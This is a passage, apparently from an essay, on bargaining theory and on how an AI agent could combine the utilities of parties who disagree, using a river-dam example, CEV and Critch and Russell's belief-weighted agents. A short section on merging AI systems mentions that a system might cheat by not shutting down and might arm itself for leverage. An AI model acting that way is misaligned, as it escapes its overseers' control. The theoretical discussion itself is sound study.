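2. No option or gamble now adds up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it into the canal would push the product above 1, but the canal already has the highest product. The dam adds up to 1.97.
3. Imagine a larger, symmetrical set of outcomes that contains all the real ones and in which no pair adds up to more than 2. By the first two conditions, the parties choose (1, 1) from it.
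4. Now remove the imaginary outcomes. The canal is still there, so by the last condition the parties still choose it.

With more than two parties, the rule multiplies all their gains together. To give some parties more power than others, we can raise each gain to its own exponent. A town of 6,000 might have six times the exponent of a village of 1,000.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Critics mostly attack the last condition. The town could complain that the farmers get everything they hoped for while it gets only 0.6, and that its hopes should count even if the dam loses. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal acceptable to both. The town and the farmers could each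 get at most 1, so the result is a lottery with a 64% chance of the canal and a 36% chance of the dam, worth about 0.75 to each of them.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution replaces Nash's last condition with monotonicity, which requires, roughly, that an improvement that helps only one party not leave that party worse off (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*). Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose the canal at first produces no power, so the town rates it 0. Nash's rule then gives a 71% chance of the dam, which is worth 0.71 to the town. If engineers add a turbine that raises the town's rating of the canal to 0.6, Nash's rule builds the canal for certain, and the value to the town falls from 0.71 to 0.6. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the turbine raises the value to the town from 0.59 to 0.75.

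But a party can exploit their rule by proposing an option that raises the best outcome it could hope for. If the town proposes a grander dam that it rates 1.1 and the farmers rate 0, the town's result rises from 0.75 to 0.77, although nobody expects to build that dam. Under Nash's rule, the proposal doesn't change the result. Neither rule is clearly better, and parties who choose between them after seeing the options will each favour the one that gives them more.

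### Reading the weights off a deal

An agent will face decisions the parties never discussed, so they may want to turn their deal into weights. One of Nash's examples shows how. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his own utility scale and Jack gains 5 on his. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall from 60 to 56.

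An agent could reach the same trade by maximizing a weighted sum of the two men's utilities, with weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If the agent moves it to Jack, Bill loses 0.17 in weighted utility and Jack gains 0.2, so the agent moves it. The box is worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill would lose 0.33 and Jack would gain 0.2, so the agent leaves it with Bill. The same test gives Nash's answer for all nine objects that the two men own.

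In general, the weight that fits Nash's deal is

wᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ).

A small extra gain e for party i raises the product by the fraction e/(uᵢ − dᵢ). If each party's weight is set to 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ) at Nash's deal, any change that raised the weighted sum of utilities would also let the parties raise the product. Nash's deal already maximizes the product, so it maximizes the weighted sum too. The party that gains least, measured in its own arbitrary units of utility, has the largest weight.

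Sometimes the weights don't determine the deal. When Ann and Bob both want the last fishing licence, the frontier (the set of Pareto-optimal results, including lotteries) is a straight line. An agent with equal weights is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the licence to either of them outright, while an agent with unequal weights gives it to whoever has the larger weight. Nash's deal is a fair coin toss, so Ann and Bob must agree on a lottery as well as on weights. They could draw the weights by lot, giving each an even chance of getting 0.51 while the other gets 0.49. The agent can then maximise an ordinary weighted sum.

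### What happens if the talks fail

When the village joins the talks, the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail, matters more than the choice of bargaining rule. Any party can make the talks fail by refusing to agree. If the river is then left alone, the villagers can get their favourite outcome by refusing every other proposal. If the town has permission to build without the others, the dam gets built when the talks fail, so the town has no reason to accept anything else.

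| If the talks fail | Town | Farm district | Village | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the river | 0 | 0 | 1 | River left alone |
| The town builds its dam | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Dam |
| Each party gets its worst rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | Canal |
| One party, drawn by lot, decides | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 95% canal, 5% river left alone |

Payments can break the deadlock in the first two cases. Suppose again that each point in the totals by head is worth $1,000 to the party concerned. Compared with an untouched river, the canal is worth $3.6 million to the town and $3 million to the farmers, and costs the villagers $0.5 million. The canal's total gain is $6.1 million, compared with $5.9 million for the dam. Nash showed that two bargainers who can pay each other end up with equal gains, and the same holds for three. Each party would gain about $2.03 million, so the villagers would allow the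 canal in return for about $2.53 million.

If the dam will be built when bargaining fails, the canal improves on that outcome by only $200,000 in total. The parties still build the canal, but the farmers and villagers have to compensate the town. The villagers' share is about $433,000, and if they can't raise it, the dam may be built instead. Whether the villagers receive $2.53 million or pay $433,000 depends entirely on who could act without the others.

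Equal profits for each party also give each villager $2,033 and each townsperson $339. If the exponents are proportional to population, everyone makes $610. Bargaining therefore still requires a choice between counting parties and counting people, which is now made by setting the exponents.

Disliking risk can reduce a party's share in a negotiation. Kıbrıs describes talks in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it must agree on a tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods. Both prefer any tariff to no agreement. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the tariff falls to 1/3. By contrast, when an agent added the parties' utilities, the villagers' dislike of risk strengthened the case for the canal.

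### Drawing the decision-maker by lot

The outcome if talks fail is often unknown or plainly unfair. In January 2010 a commenter on LessWrong suggested a way to give everyone an equal start. Each person in a group would get an AI with that person's utility function, and an announcement would say that one of the AIs, drawn at random, will take over the universe at a set time. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help in enforcing whatever they agreed. If they all agreed to a joint plan, it would no longer matter which AI won the draw. Another commenter replied that powerful people, who had worked for their power, would ridicule the scheme and fight it.

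This is the random-dictator baseline. On the river, each party has one chance in three of getting its way, so the town expects (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.53. The farmers expect 0.43 and the villagers 0.50. A certain canal would give the villagers exactly 0.50, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to it. The deal has to add a small chance of an untouched river. If the chance of the canal is c, the product of the gains is

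(0.6c − 0.533)(c − 0.433)(0.5 − 0.5c),

which is largest when c is about 0.95. The town ends up with 0.57, the farmers with 0.95 and the villagers with 0.53. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the canal a 94% chance, provided the farmers may keep a surplus that costs the others nothing.

The weights that fit this deal, scaled to add up to 1, are about 0.416 for the town, 0.028 for the farmers and 0.556 for the village. They would be hard to defend on moral grounds. The farmers get almost no weight because they do well out of any deal that the other two would accept. The canal and an untouched river score the same under these weights, so the agent also needs the 95:5 lottery. If the 5% outcome comes up, the town and the farmers will want to reopen the talks, so they must commit to the result before the draw.

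Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that adding a terrible option can move a disagreement point, even if nobody would choose that option. Suppose bargaining starts from everyone's worst option. If the engineers propose draining the river, the villagers' worst outcome gets worse, which weakens their bargaining position. A random-dictator baseline avoids this problem because draining the river is nobody's favourite option.

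### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used a similar lottery a year earlier, for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives a 51% majority a reason to bargain with the other delegates, and the actual rule means the person never has to act on an option that almost no delegate supports.

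*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) applies the idea to a diner choosing between pork pie, clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that favours the pie, but all her other theories object to it, and one with 10% credence also objects to clams. The delegates would probably settle on the curry, which few of them like best but none strongly opposes. Newberry and Ord prefer not to call the lottery "random dictator", because the delegates bargain first and the winning vote may be for a compromise.

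However, bargaining only helps when the parties have something to trade. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, uses Nash's rule for the bargaining and finds that it gives the same result as the lottery when there are only two options. Under this rule, someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is fine and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong should eat it with a probability of 90%. The theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong gets no extra influence, however serious the wrong is.

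Bargaining works better when several questions are settled together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a woman must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give her money to homeless people or spend it on preventing human extinction. She gives equal probability to two theories, one that puts most weight on the money question and one that puts most weight on the killing. If she settles each question separately, she tosses a coin both times, and each theory's expected score is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she settles them together, she can follow each theory on the question it weights more heavily, and both score 9. Similarly, the village could give way on a road in return for the river. But the result then depends on which decisions someone groups together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the method. They tentatively prefer one way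 of adding up the theories' scores.

Bargaining also handles indifferent parties badly. When an agent adds utilities, the shopkeeper in Peru who doesn't care about the river has no effect on the ranking. Under Nash's rule, her gain is always 0, so every product is 0 and the rule can't choose between options. The convener would have to leave her out, but if she cared very slightly, she would have the same bargaining power as a fisherman.

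### Profiting from a wish to harm others

Arbital suggests a parliament of this kind for CEV, with extrapolated people in place of moral theories. Each delegate negotiates as if the vote would be decided by chance, so the design already includes the random-dictator baseline.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects that this baseline rewards people who want others to suffer. If a few fanatics sincerely believe that all heretics deserve the worst punishment an AI can devise, their delegates' votes seem to have a small chance of bringing it about. To remove that chance, everyone else's delegates may agree to a milder punishment that is certain to happen. This punishment can still be appalling if the AI can devise something far worse.

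The same thing can happen in the river example. Suppose there is a disaster worth −10 to the town and −10 to the farmers, and the villagers like it slightly better than an untouched river. If the villagers win the draw, they will choose the disaster. The town's baseline falls to (1 + 0.6 − 10)/3 = −2.8 and the farmers' to −2.9, while the villagers' stays at 0.50. Leaving the river alone gives a product of gains of 2.8 × 2.9 × 0.5 = 4.06. A 10% chance of the canal would cut this to about 3.86, and no other lottery gives a higher product than leaving the river alone for certain. The villagers get almost everything they want and the others get 0, although nobody has made a threat or suffered the disaster.

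| Disaster's worth to each neighbour | Chance of the canal | Chance that the river is left alone |
|---|---|---|
| No such wish | 95% | 5% |
| −1 | 75% | 25% |
| −3 | 45% | 55% |
| −10 | 0% | 100% |

An agent that added the original ratings, counting each individual once, would still build the canal, because the disaster would score −89,000. But adding can also go wrong if the agent gives each party one share and rescales the ratings to cover the new range. An untouched river would then beat the canal by 2.82 to 2.46.

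Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people are trolls who want to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The lottery's expected value for the others is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would rather have nothing, so the trolls can demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. He calls this "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

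The trolls can demand more than Nash's rule would give them. Suppose 99 people want Heaven and one troll likes owning the future almost as much as creating Hell. With Yudkowsky's figures, Nash's rule gives the 99 a 98% chance of Heaven. It gives the troll everything only when Hell is about 9,900 times as bad as Heaven is good. The majority's size also protects it in the river case. If the lots and the exponents follow population, the disaster has to be worth about −105 to each neighbour before the river is certain to stay untouched. Cederborg's objection still holds, though, because a very capable AI could devise a Hell bad enough for Nash's rule to give the troll everything.

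### Baselines that ignore threats

In his note, Yudkowsky rejects the baseline without naming a replacement. One candidate is a baseline that ignores threats. A threat is a plan to do harm that a party would not otherwise do, in order to win concessions. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that neither person can affect the other without consent. Bostrom wanted the delegates in his parliament not to use blackmail, but he admitted that he had no full definition of it, in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*.

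A natural test is to ask what each party would do if it knew that nobody would offer it anything to stop. If the town says it will dump waste in the river unless the village signs, but has no other reason to dump it, the baseline should leave the waste out. If the villagers say they will sue over the dam, and would sue anyway, the baseline should include the lawsuit. Applying the test requires working out each party's motives, which is difficult when every party has a reason to hide them.

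Even a perfect test for bluffing would not answer Cederborg's objection, because his fanatics would carry out the punishment if they got no concessions. A party could also turn a bluff into a real wish by building an AI representative that wants the harm.

Another suggestion from the 2010 discussion was to put a floor under each delegate's utility, so that no outcome counts as worse than the baseline. The delegate then has nothing to fear from a threat. But it would also accept a gamble with a small chance of catastrophe, because it would treat the catastrophe as no worse than a failed negotiation. The floor also doesn't help the town against the villagers' wish, because it is set at the value of the lottery, which the disaster has already lowered to −2.8.

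A simpler fix is to start from a fixed state of affairs, such as an untouched river. Nobody can change this baseline by wishing or threatening, but it gives a veto to whoever likes things as they are. That seems fair when the veto belongs to the villagers, who would lose their living if the river were dammed. It would seem less fair if the town already had a dam that had ruined the villagers and could refuse to take it down.

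The most direct answer to Cederborg is to exclude malicious wishes from the baseline. If the villagers may not choose the disaster when they win the draw, they choose an untouched river, and the baseline returns to 0.53, 0.43 and 0.50. Cederborg's own version counts a preference about a person only if she would approve of counting it or it expresses concern for her wellbeing. This works in the river example, but someone must decide which preferences are about whom. The dam ruins the villagers as surely as some disasters would, and the rule allows the town's preference for it only because the town wants electricity and is indifferent to the ruin.

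### AI systems that merge

Bargaining could also settle conflicts between AI systems with different goals that could otherwise fight. Two such systems might agree on a design for a joint successor, build it where both can inspect the work, hand over their resources step by step and then shut down. If both obey the expected-utility axioms and hold the same beliefs, a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can achieve any efficient deal, with a lottery over the weights where the frontier of possible deals is flat. This scheme is speculative. Today's AI systems have no explicit utility functions that anyone could read off and add, and a system might cheat by not shutting down at the end.

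The disagreement point here is a war. Suppose two systems each want as large a share of some resources as they can get. A war would destroy 20% of the resources and the winner would take the rest. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting. Merging saves the 20% that a war would destroy, and they split that equally, so each gets half of the total. If one system builds enough weapons to raise its chance of winning to 70%, the expected shares from war become 56% and 24%, and their shares from merging become 66% and 34%. That system would therefore give up as much as 16% of the resources to arm itself, even if both are sure that no war will come. If they agree before either has armed, neither has to use resources on weapons.

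A system with a secret weapon would want a larger share of the resources but might lose its advantage by revealing the weapon. The other system could promise it a larger share if an inspection confirms the claim, as long as both trust the inspector and the promise. Without such an arrangement, the two may expect different results from a war. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 0.56 of the resources by fighting. Together they demand 1.12 times the resources available, so no division can satisfy both.

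## Combining parties who disagree about the facts

Disagreement about facts can stop two rival AI systems from making peace, and it also complicates combining the utilities of parties who don't want to fight. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. If they don't, they may all prefer a plan that doesn't maximize any fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

### A cake of unknown colour

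Critch and Russell show this with a robot that must divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares what colour it is. Nobody has seen the cake yet, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green.

| Plan | If red (Alice, Bob) | If green (Alice, Bob) | Alice expects | Bob expects |
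|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to whoever guessed right | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |

The second plan is a bet on the colour. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it, so both prefer it to splitting.

A robot with fixed weights would not carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. These scores don't depend on the colour, so the robot splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Bob would still never get more than half.

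### How the weights move

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent has to do two things when its principals hold different beliefs. It must judge how good an action is for each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the agent has observed. If party i starts with weight wᵢ and gave probability Pᵢ(o) to observation o, its new weight is

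wᵢ × Pᵢ(o).

To see why, consider the plans available before anyone sees the cake. Since the robot can also choose between plans by lottery, the possible pairs of expected utilities form a shape without dents, as in the geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Every Pareto-optimal plan therefore maximises some weighted sum of what Alice expects and what Bob expects. If the weights are a and b, that sum is

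0.9a × (Alice's utility if red) + 0.1b × (Bob's utility if red) + 0.1a × (Alice's utility if green) + 0.9b × (Bob's utility if green).

Only the first two terms depend on what the robot does with a red cake, so when it sees one, it should act as if the weights were 0.9a and 0.1b.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would then score only 18, less than the 20 for splitting it, so the robot would split it. Both would want this, because a bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

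If the parties have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all their weights by the same number. The ratios between the weights therefore never change, and the agent maximises Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum of utilities.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell) gives another description of the same agent, in which a coin toss has put it either in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts, or in one where the same holds for Bob. The agent's weights are then its probabilities of being in each world, and it updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits that this interpretation is somewhat unnatural, because it links being right about the world with having the right goals.

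The effect can become large over time. Suppose the town thinks the fish count has an 80% chance of meeting its target each spring, while the village thinks the chance is 40%. If the count falls short five springs in a row, the town gave this a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and the village 0.6⁵ = 0.078. Even if the town began with six times the village's weight, it now has only 2.4% of their combined weight. The agent will then largely ignore the town's need for electricity, even though a bad forecast about fish is no evidence that the town needs less of it.

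The same rule could hurt the village. If the town employs a hydrologist and the villagers rely on what their grandparents told them, the villagers may forecast badly and lose influence because they lack education. A child or a person born in 2100 has no forecasts of their own, so their weight would depend on how well a guardian predicts. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a party should count because of what it has to lose.

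### What the parties must know and accept

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still doesn't change its mind. Critch and Russell call this a "persistent disagreement" and describe the assumption as critical. If Alice knew that Bob had spoken to the baker, his confidence in green would give her good reason to doubt red and not to bet against him.

Parties should disagree about facts less often than they do. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they update the same initial beliefs by Bayes' rule and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If they still disagree under those conditions, they must have started from different beliefs or reasoned differently. In practice, people who disagree often haven't heard each other's evidence, so the convener should make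 them share it before she lets an agent settle bets between them. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for another's information.

A party might also refuse a Pareto-optimal plan. Suppose Alice is still 90% sure of red, but Bob thinks that red and green are equally likely. With equal starting weights, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Bob expects 25 from this, but Alice expects only 18, so she would rather split the cake whatever its colour. If we raise her starting weight to 0.55, the robot gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob. Alice then expects 27, but Bob expects only 15, so he would refuse this plan.

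Both would accept a plan between these two. If the cake is green, Bob gets it all. If it is red, the robot gives it all to Alice with a 30% chance and otherwise splits it. Alice's expected utility is 20.7 and Bob's is 22. To carry out this plan, the robot needs a starting weight for Alice of exactly 10/19, which leaves it indifferent between its two options for a red cake. It must also be told to use the lottery to choose between them. The theorem describes the efficient plans but doesn't provide a way to choose one that every party prefers to walking away, which Critch lists as an open problem.

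The parties must also keep to the plan after the bet is settled. Someone who has lost a whole cake may want to replace the robot, and a town that has lost nearly all its influence over a river will probably try to switch the agent off. The convener could set a minimum weight for each party. The parties would then expect to gain less from betting, but the loser would have a reason to stay.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), Pitis points out another weakness of the bargain, which is that it is bad for the parties as a group if the agent knows more than they do. Suppose the villagers are sure that a fish ladder will work, but the agent has a much better model of the river, which predicts that the ladder will fail. If the agent judges the villagers' interests by their beliefs, it may build the ladder anyway. Pitis concludes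 that it would be worth trying to agree on the probabilities instead.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40, while the cake bet gives 30 to one person and nothing to the other, whatever the colour turns out to be. Both parties want the bet only because each thinks the other is mistaken.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back down, but each is confident of winning, so both prefer to fight. They can't both win, and one of them will die. Their unanimous preference gives a friend who could stop the duel little reason to let it go ahead.

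The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a group choosing a voting rule before it votes on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of the group is on their side, so everyone welcomes a rule requiring a two-thirds majority, though at least one side is wrong.

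Unlike the cake bet, most trade depends on people wanting different things. If Bill likes the ball less than Jack does, both can gain from exchanging it, and neither has to be wrong about anything. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that tastes can't be wrong, whereas a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They would count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

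A defender of the bet could reply that adults may gamble if they want to, and that an agent that overrules both its owners is hardly serving them. Critch and Russell also have a practical reason for offering such deals. They worry that if two countries find a shared AI system unattractive, each may build its own and hurry to finish first. Letting the system settle their bets could be worth some waste if it persuades them to share one.

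Both sides seem right about different questions. The theorem identifies which plans the parties would want to sign, and the critics explain why a convener who cares about the parties might not help them sign. Betting is easier to defend when the stakes are small and everyone who could lose takes part in the negotiation and understands the bet. It is much harder to defend when a guardian stakes a child's river on a forecast, or when the loser cannot recover.

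### Averaging beliefs and values separately

The alternative is to give the agent one set of beliefs and one utility function, each built separately from those of the parties. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler do this by requiring the agent to follow a shared preference only when the choice depends on probabilities that everyone accepts. The agent's utility function is then a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. In the cake example, equal weights give a 50% chance of red. The bet is then worth 15 to each person, and the robot splits the cake.

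A convener can do this only if she knows which part of a rating is belief. Suppose the villagers would like the canal as much as an untouched river if the fish survived, and as little as the dam if the fish died. Their rating of 0.5 then means they think the fish have a 50% chance of surviving. The canal wins by head as long as the villagers rate it above 0.3. If the town's engineers put the chance at 20%, and the agent adopts their estimate but keeps the villagers' preferences, the village's rating falls to 0.2 and the dam wins 6,900 to 6,800.

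| Whose belief the agent uses | Chance that the fish survive | Canal | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers' | 50% | **7,100** | 6,900 |
| The engineers' | 20% | 6,800 | **6,900** |
| The average of the two | 35% | **6,950** | 6,900 |
| The average weighted by head (6,000 to 1,000) | 24% | 6,843 | **6,900** |

It makes sense to weight people's values by head count, because each person's life matters, but the convener should weight their beliefs by how much they know. 6,000 townspeople who have all read the same engineers' report add no evidence to it. The beliefs of a biologist who has studied other canals may deserve more weight than those of the town and the village together.

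The parties can also lie about what they believe. If the agent averages the two reports equally, the town can pull the average below 30% by claiming that the fish have less than a 10% chance. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a result by Bahel and Sprumont for cases in which both tastes and beliefs differ. If nobody can gain by lying and the rule respects unanimous choices, then in each possible state of the world a single party gets its way.

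Separate averaging also has to overrule some unanimous preferences, as it did with the cake. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) traces this finding to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995). If the parties' beliefs differ, an agent that maximises expected utility and always respects unanimity has to ignore at least one party.

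To see why, suppose the robot believes there is a 50% chance that the cake is red, and it can offer a gamble in which Alice gains 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and loses 2 if it is green. Bob is unaffected. Alice believes the chance of red is 90%, so she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. She wants the gamble and Bob doesn't mind, but the robot expects her to lose half a unit, so it refuses unless her weight is zero. A similar gamble exists whenever the robot's probability differs from Alice's, so the robot must share her belief exactly if it gives her any weight. The same is true of Bob. Since Alice and Bob disagree, the robot can respect every unanimous preference only by giving one of them zero weight. The argument requires gambles that affect only one party, and these may not exist if all the options are dams and canals.

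The agent can sometimes give weight to parties who disagree about the facts if their beliefs are vague. Nakamura describes a result by Eric Danan and colleagues for parties who each hold a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good at every probability in that range. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is between 60% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 40% and 70%. The agent can give weight to both as long as its own range stays between 60% and 70%. If Alice's and Bob's ranges don't overlap, it again has to ignore someone.

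Nakamura's own result shows that this solution is fragile. When parties find some probabilities within their range more plausible than others, the agent can give weight to everyone only if some probability is most plausible to all of them. If Alice considers 65% most plausible and Bob 64%, the agent has to ignore one of them. One percentage point is too small a difference to justify excluding a party, so the result is a good reason to relax the demand for unanimity.

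In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), Kurata and Nakamura find a similar problem when parties have the same vague beliefs. Two politicians are considering a reform that will give one of them 30 units of utility and take 70 from the other, and events abroad will determine who wins. The status quo gives both 0. Each politician puts the chance of winning anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80%, the reform would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good. If the agent has to respect this shared doubt, it can't conclude that either, even though the reform lowers the politicians' total utility by 40 units whatever happens abroad.

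Kurata and Nakamura therefore ask the agent to respect shared doubts only when the parties want the same outcomes. In that case, for each pairing of a belief one party finds plausible with a belief the other finds plausible, the agent must keep some average of the two. Suppose a reform would gain both politicians 30 if a certain event happens and lose them 70 otherwise, and one puts the event's chance at 60–80% while the other puts it at 20–30%. The rule forbids the agent from simply adopting 80%, which would favour the reform even though each politician has a plausible belief under which it does harm.

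Restricting unanimity to shared beliefs doesn't ensure that the agent uses everything the parties know. In a race between three horses, one person might know that horse 1 is lame and another that horse 2 is. Each gives the two remaining horses an even chance. They agree that horse 3 has a 50% chance, so both consider a bet on it as good as a bet against it. But together they know enough to be sure that it will win. Mongin and Pivato called this problem "complementary ignorance". Averaging the probabilities leaves horse 3 at 50%. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that multiplying them together and rescaling (a geometric average) gives it 100%.

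Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation* that a planner who knows the parties' beliefs well enough to tell where they agree already knows enough to combine their private information. For the river, this means the convener should ask the engineers and the fishermen what they have seen before she averages anything.

### Parties with different patience

Parties can agree on every fact and still cause trouble for a fixed sum if some of them care less about the future than others. Pitis illustrates this with one person who has two aims, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value for each day of delay. If we add the two values, the possible plans compare as follows:

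| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | **3.20** |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the parties discount the future at different rates, an agent must take into account what has already happened in order to obey the expected-utility axioms, be indifferent whenever all the parties are, and still want tomorrow what it plans today. As with the cake, the solution is to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains for the party when the reward is delayed by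 one step.

On the second day in the example, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person works, as planned.

This rule gives more patient parties more influence over time. If the town values next year at 90% of this year and the village values it at 98%, equal weights today become about 15% for the town and 85% for the village after twenty years. The objection about contradictory beliefs has less force here, because impatience isn't a factual mistake that a survey of the river could correct. But Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount rate that an agent should use for everyone.

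A perfectly consistent agent follows the preferences of whoever was there on the first day, so people who join the village later would live under weights that their grandparents chose. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets old weights. At each step it mixes the weights it has carried forward with the parties' current starting weights, for example in a ratio of 95 to 5.

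To test this, Pitis supposes that over the first ten days the person comes to value an occasional day off. With the 95 to 5 mixture, the agent plays once, works for 23 days and then takes every tenth day off. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.163, compared with 3.200 for working forever after one day of play. The people who set up the agent would therefore lose about 1% of what they wanted, and those who came later would not have to live by the original plan.

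## Protecting a party from what others want done to it

Suppose the canal could take either of two routes. One follows the riverbank and is the canal the parties have been discussing. The other cuts through the village and would drive the villagers out. Both carry the same water at the same cost, and the farmers don't mind which the agent picks. But many townspeople dislike the fishermen and would be glad to see them go, so the town rates the village route at 0.75 and the riverbank route at 0.6. The villagers rate the village route at 0, as low as the dam. By head, the totals are

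- riverbank route: 7,100
- village route: 6,000 × 0.75 + 3,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 0 = 7,500.

The agent digs through the village, even though the villagers have standing, a seat, an honest headcount and accurate ratings. Each villager loses 0.5 and each townsperson gains only 0.15, but there are six times as many townspeople. Any gain above about 0.083 per townsperson would have been enough to outweigh the villagers' loss.

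Being counted in a shared utility function protects a party less as the group grows. Suppose an AI system serves eight billion people, and nearly all of them would slightly enjoy seeing one woman punished. Even if her suffering is a million times as large as the pleasure each of them takes in it, their combined pleasure outweighs it by about 8,000 to one, so counting her utility will not prevent the punishment unless she can change their minds.

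### Two readers and one book

An obvious remedy is to let each person decide some matters alone, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly, whatever most of their neighbours prefer. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a little of this control can conflict with the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do.

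His best-known example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would be even happier if Prude had to. Their ratings might be:

| Option | Prude | Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 0.4 | 1 | **1.4** |
| Lewd reads it | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
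| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The proof needs only the order of each man's ratings:

1. Lewd may decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. He wants to read it, so the group must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Prude has the same right over his own reading. He doesn't want to read it, so the group must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
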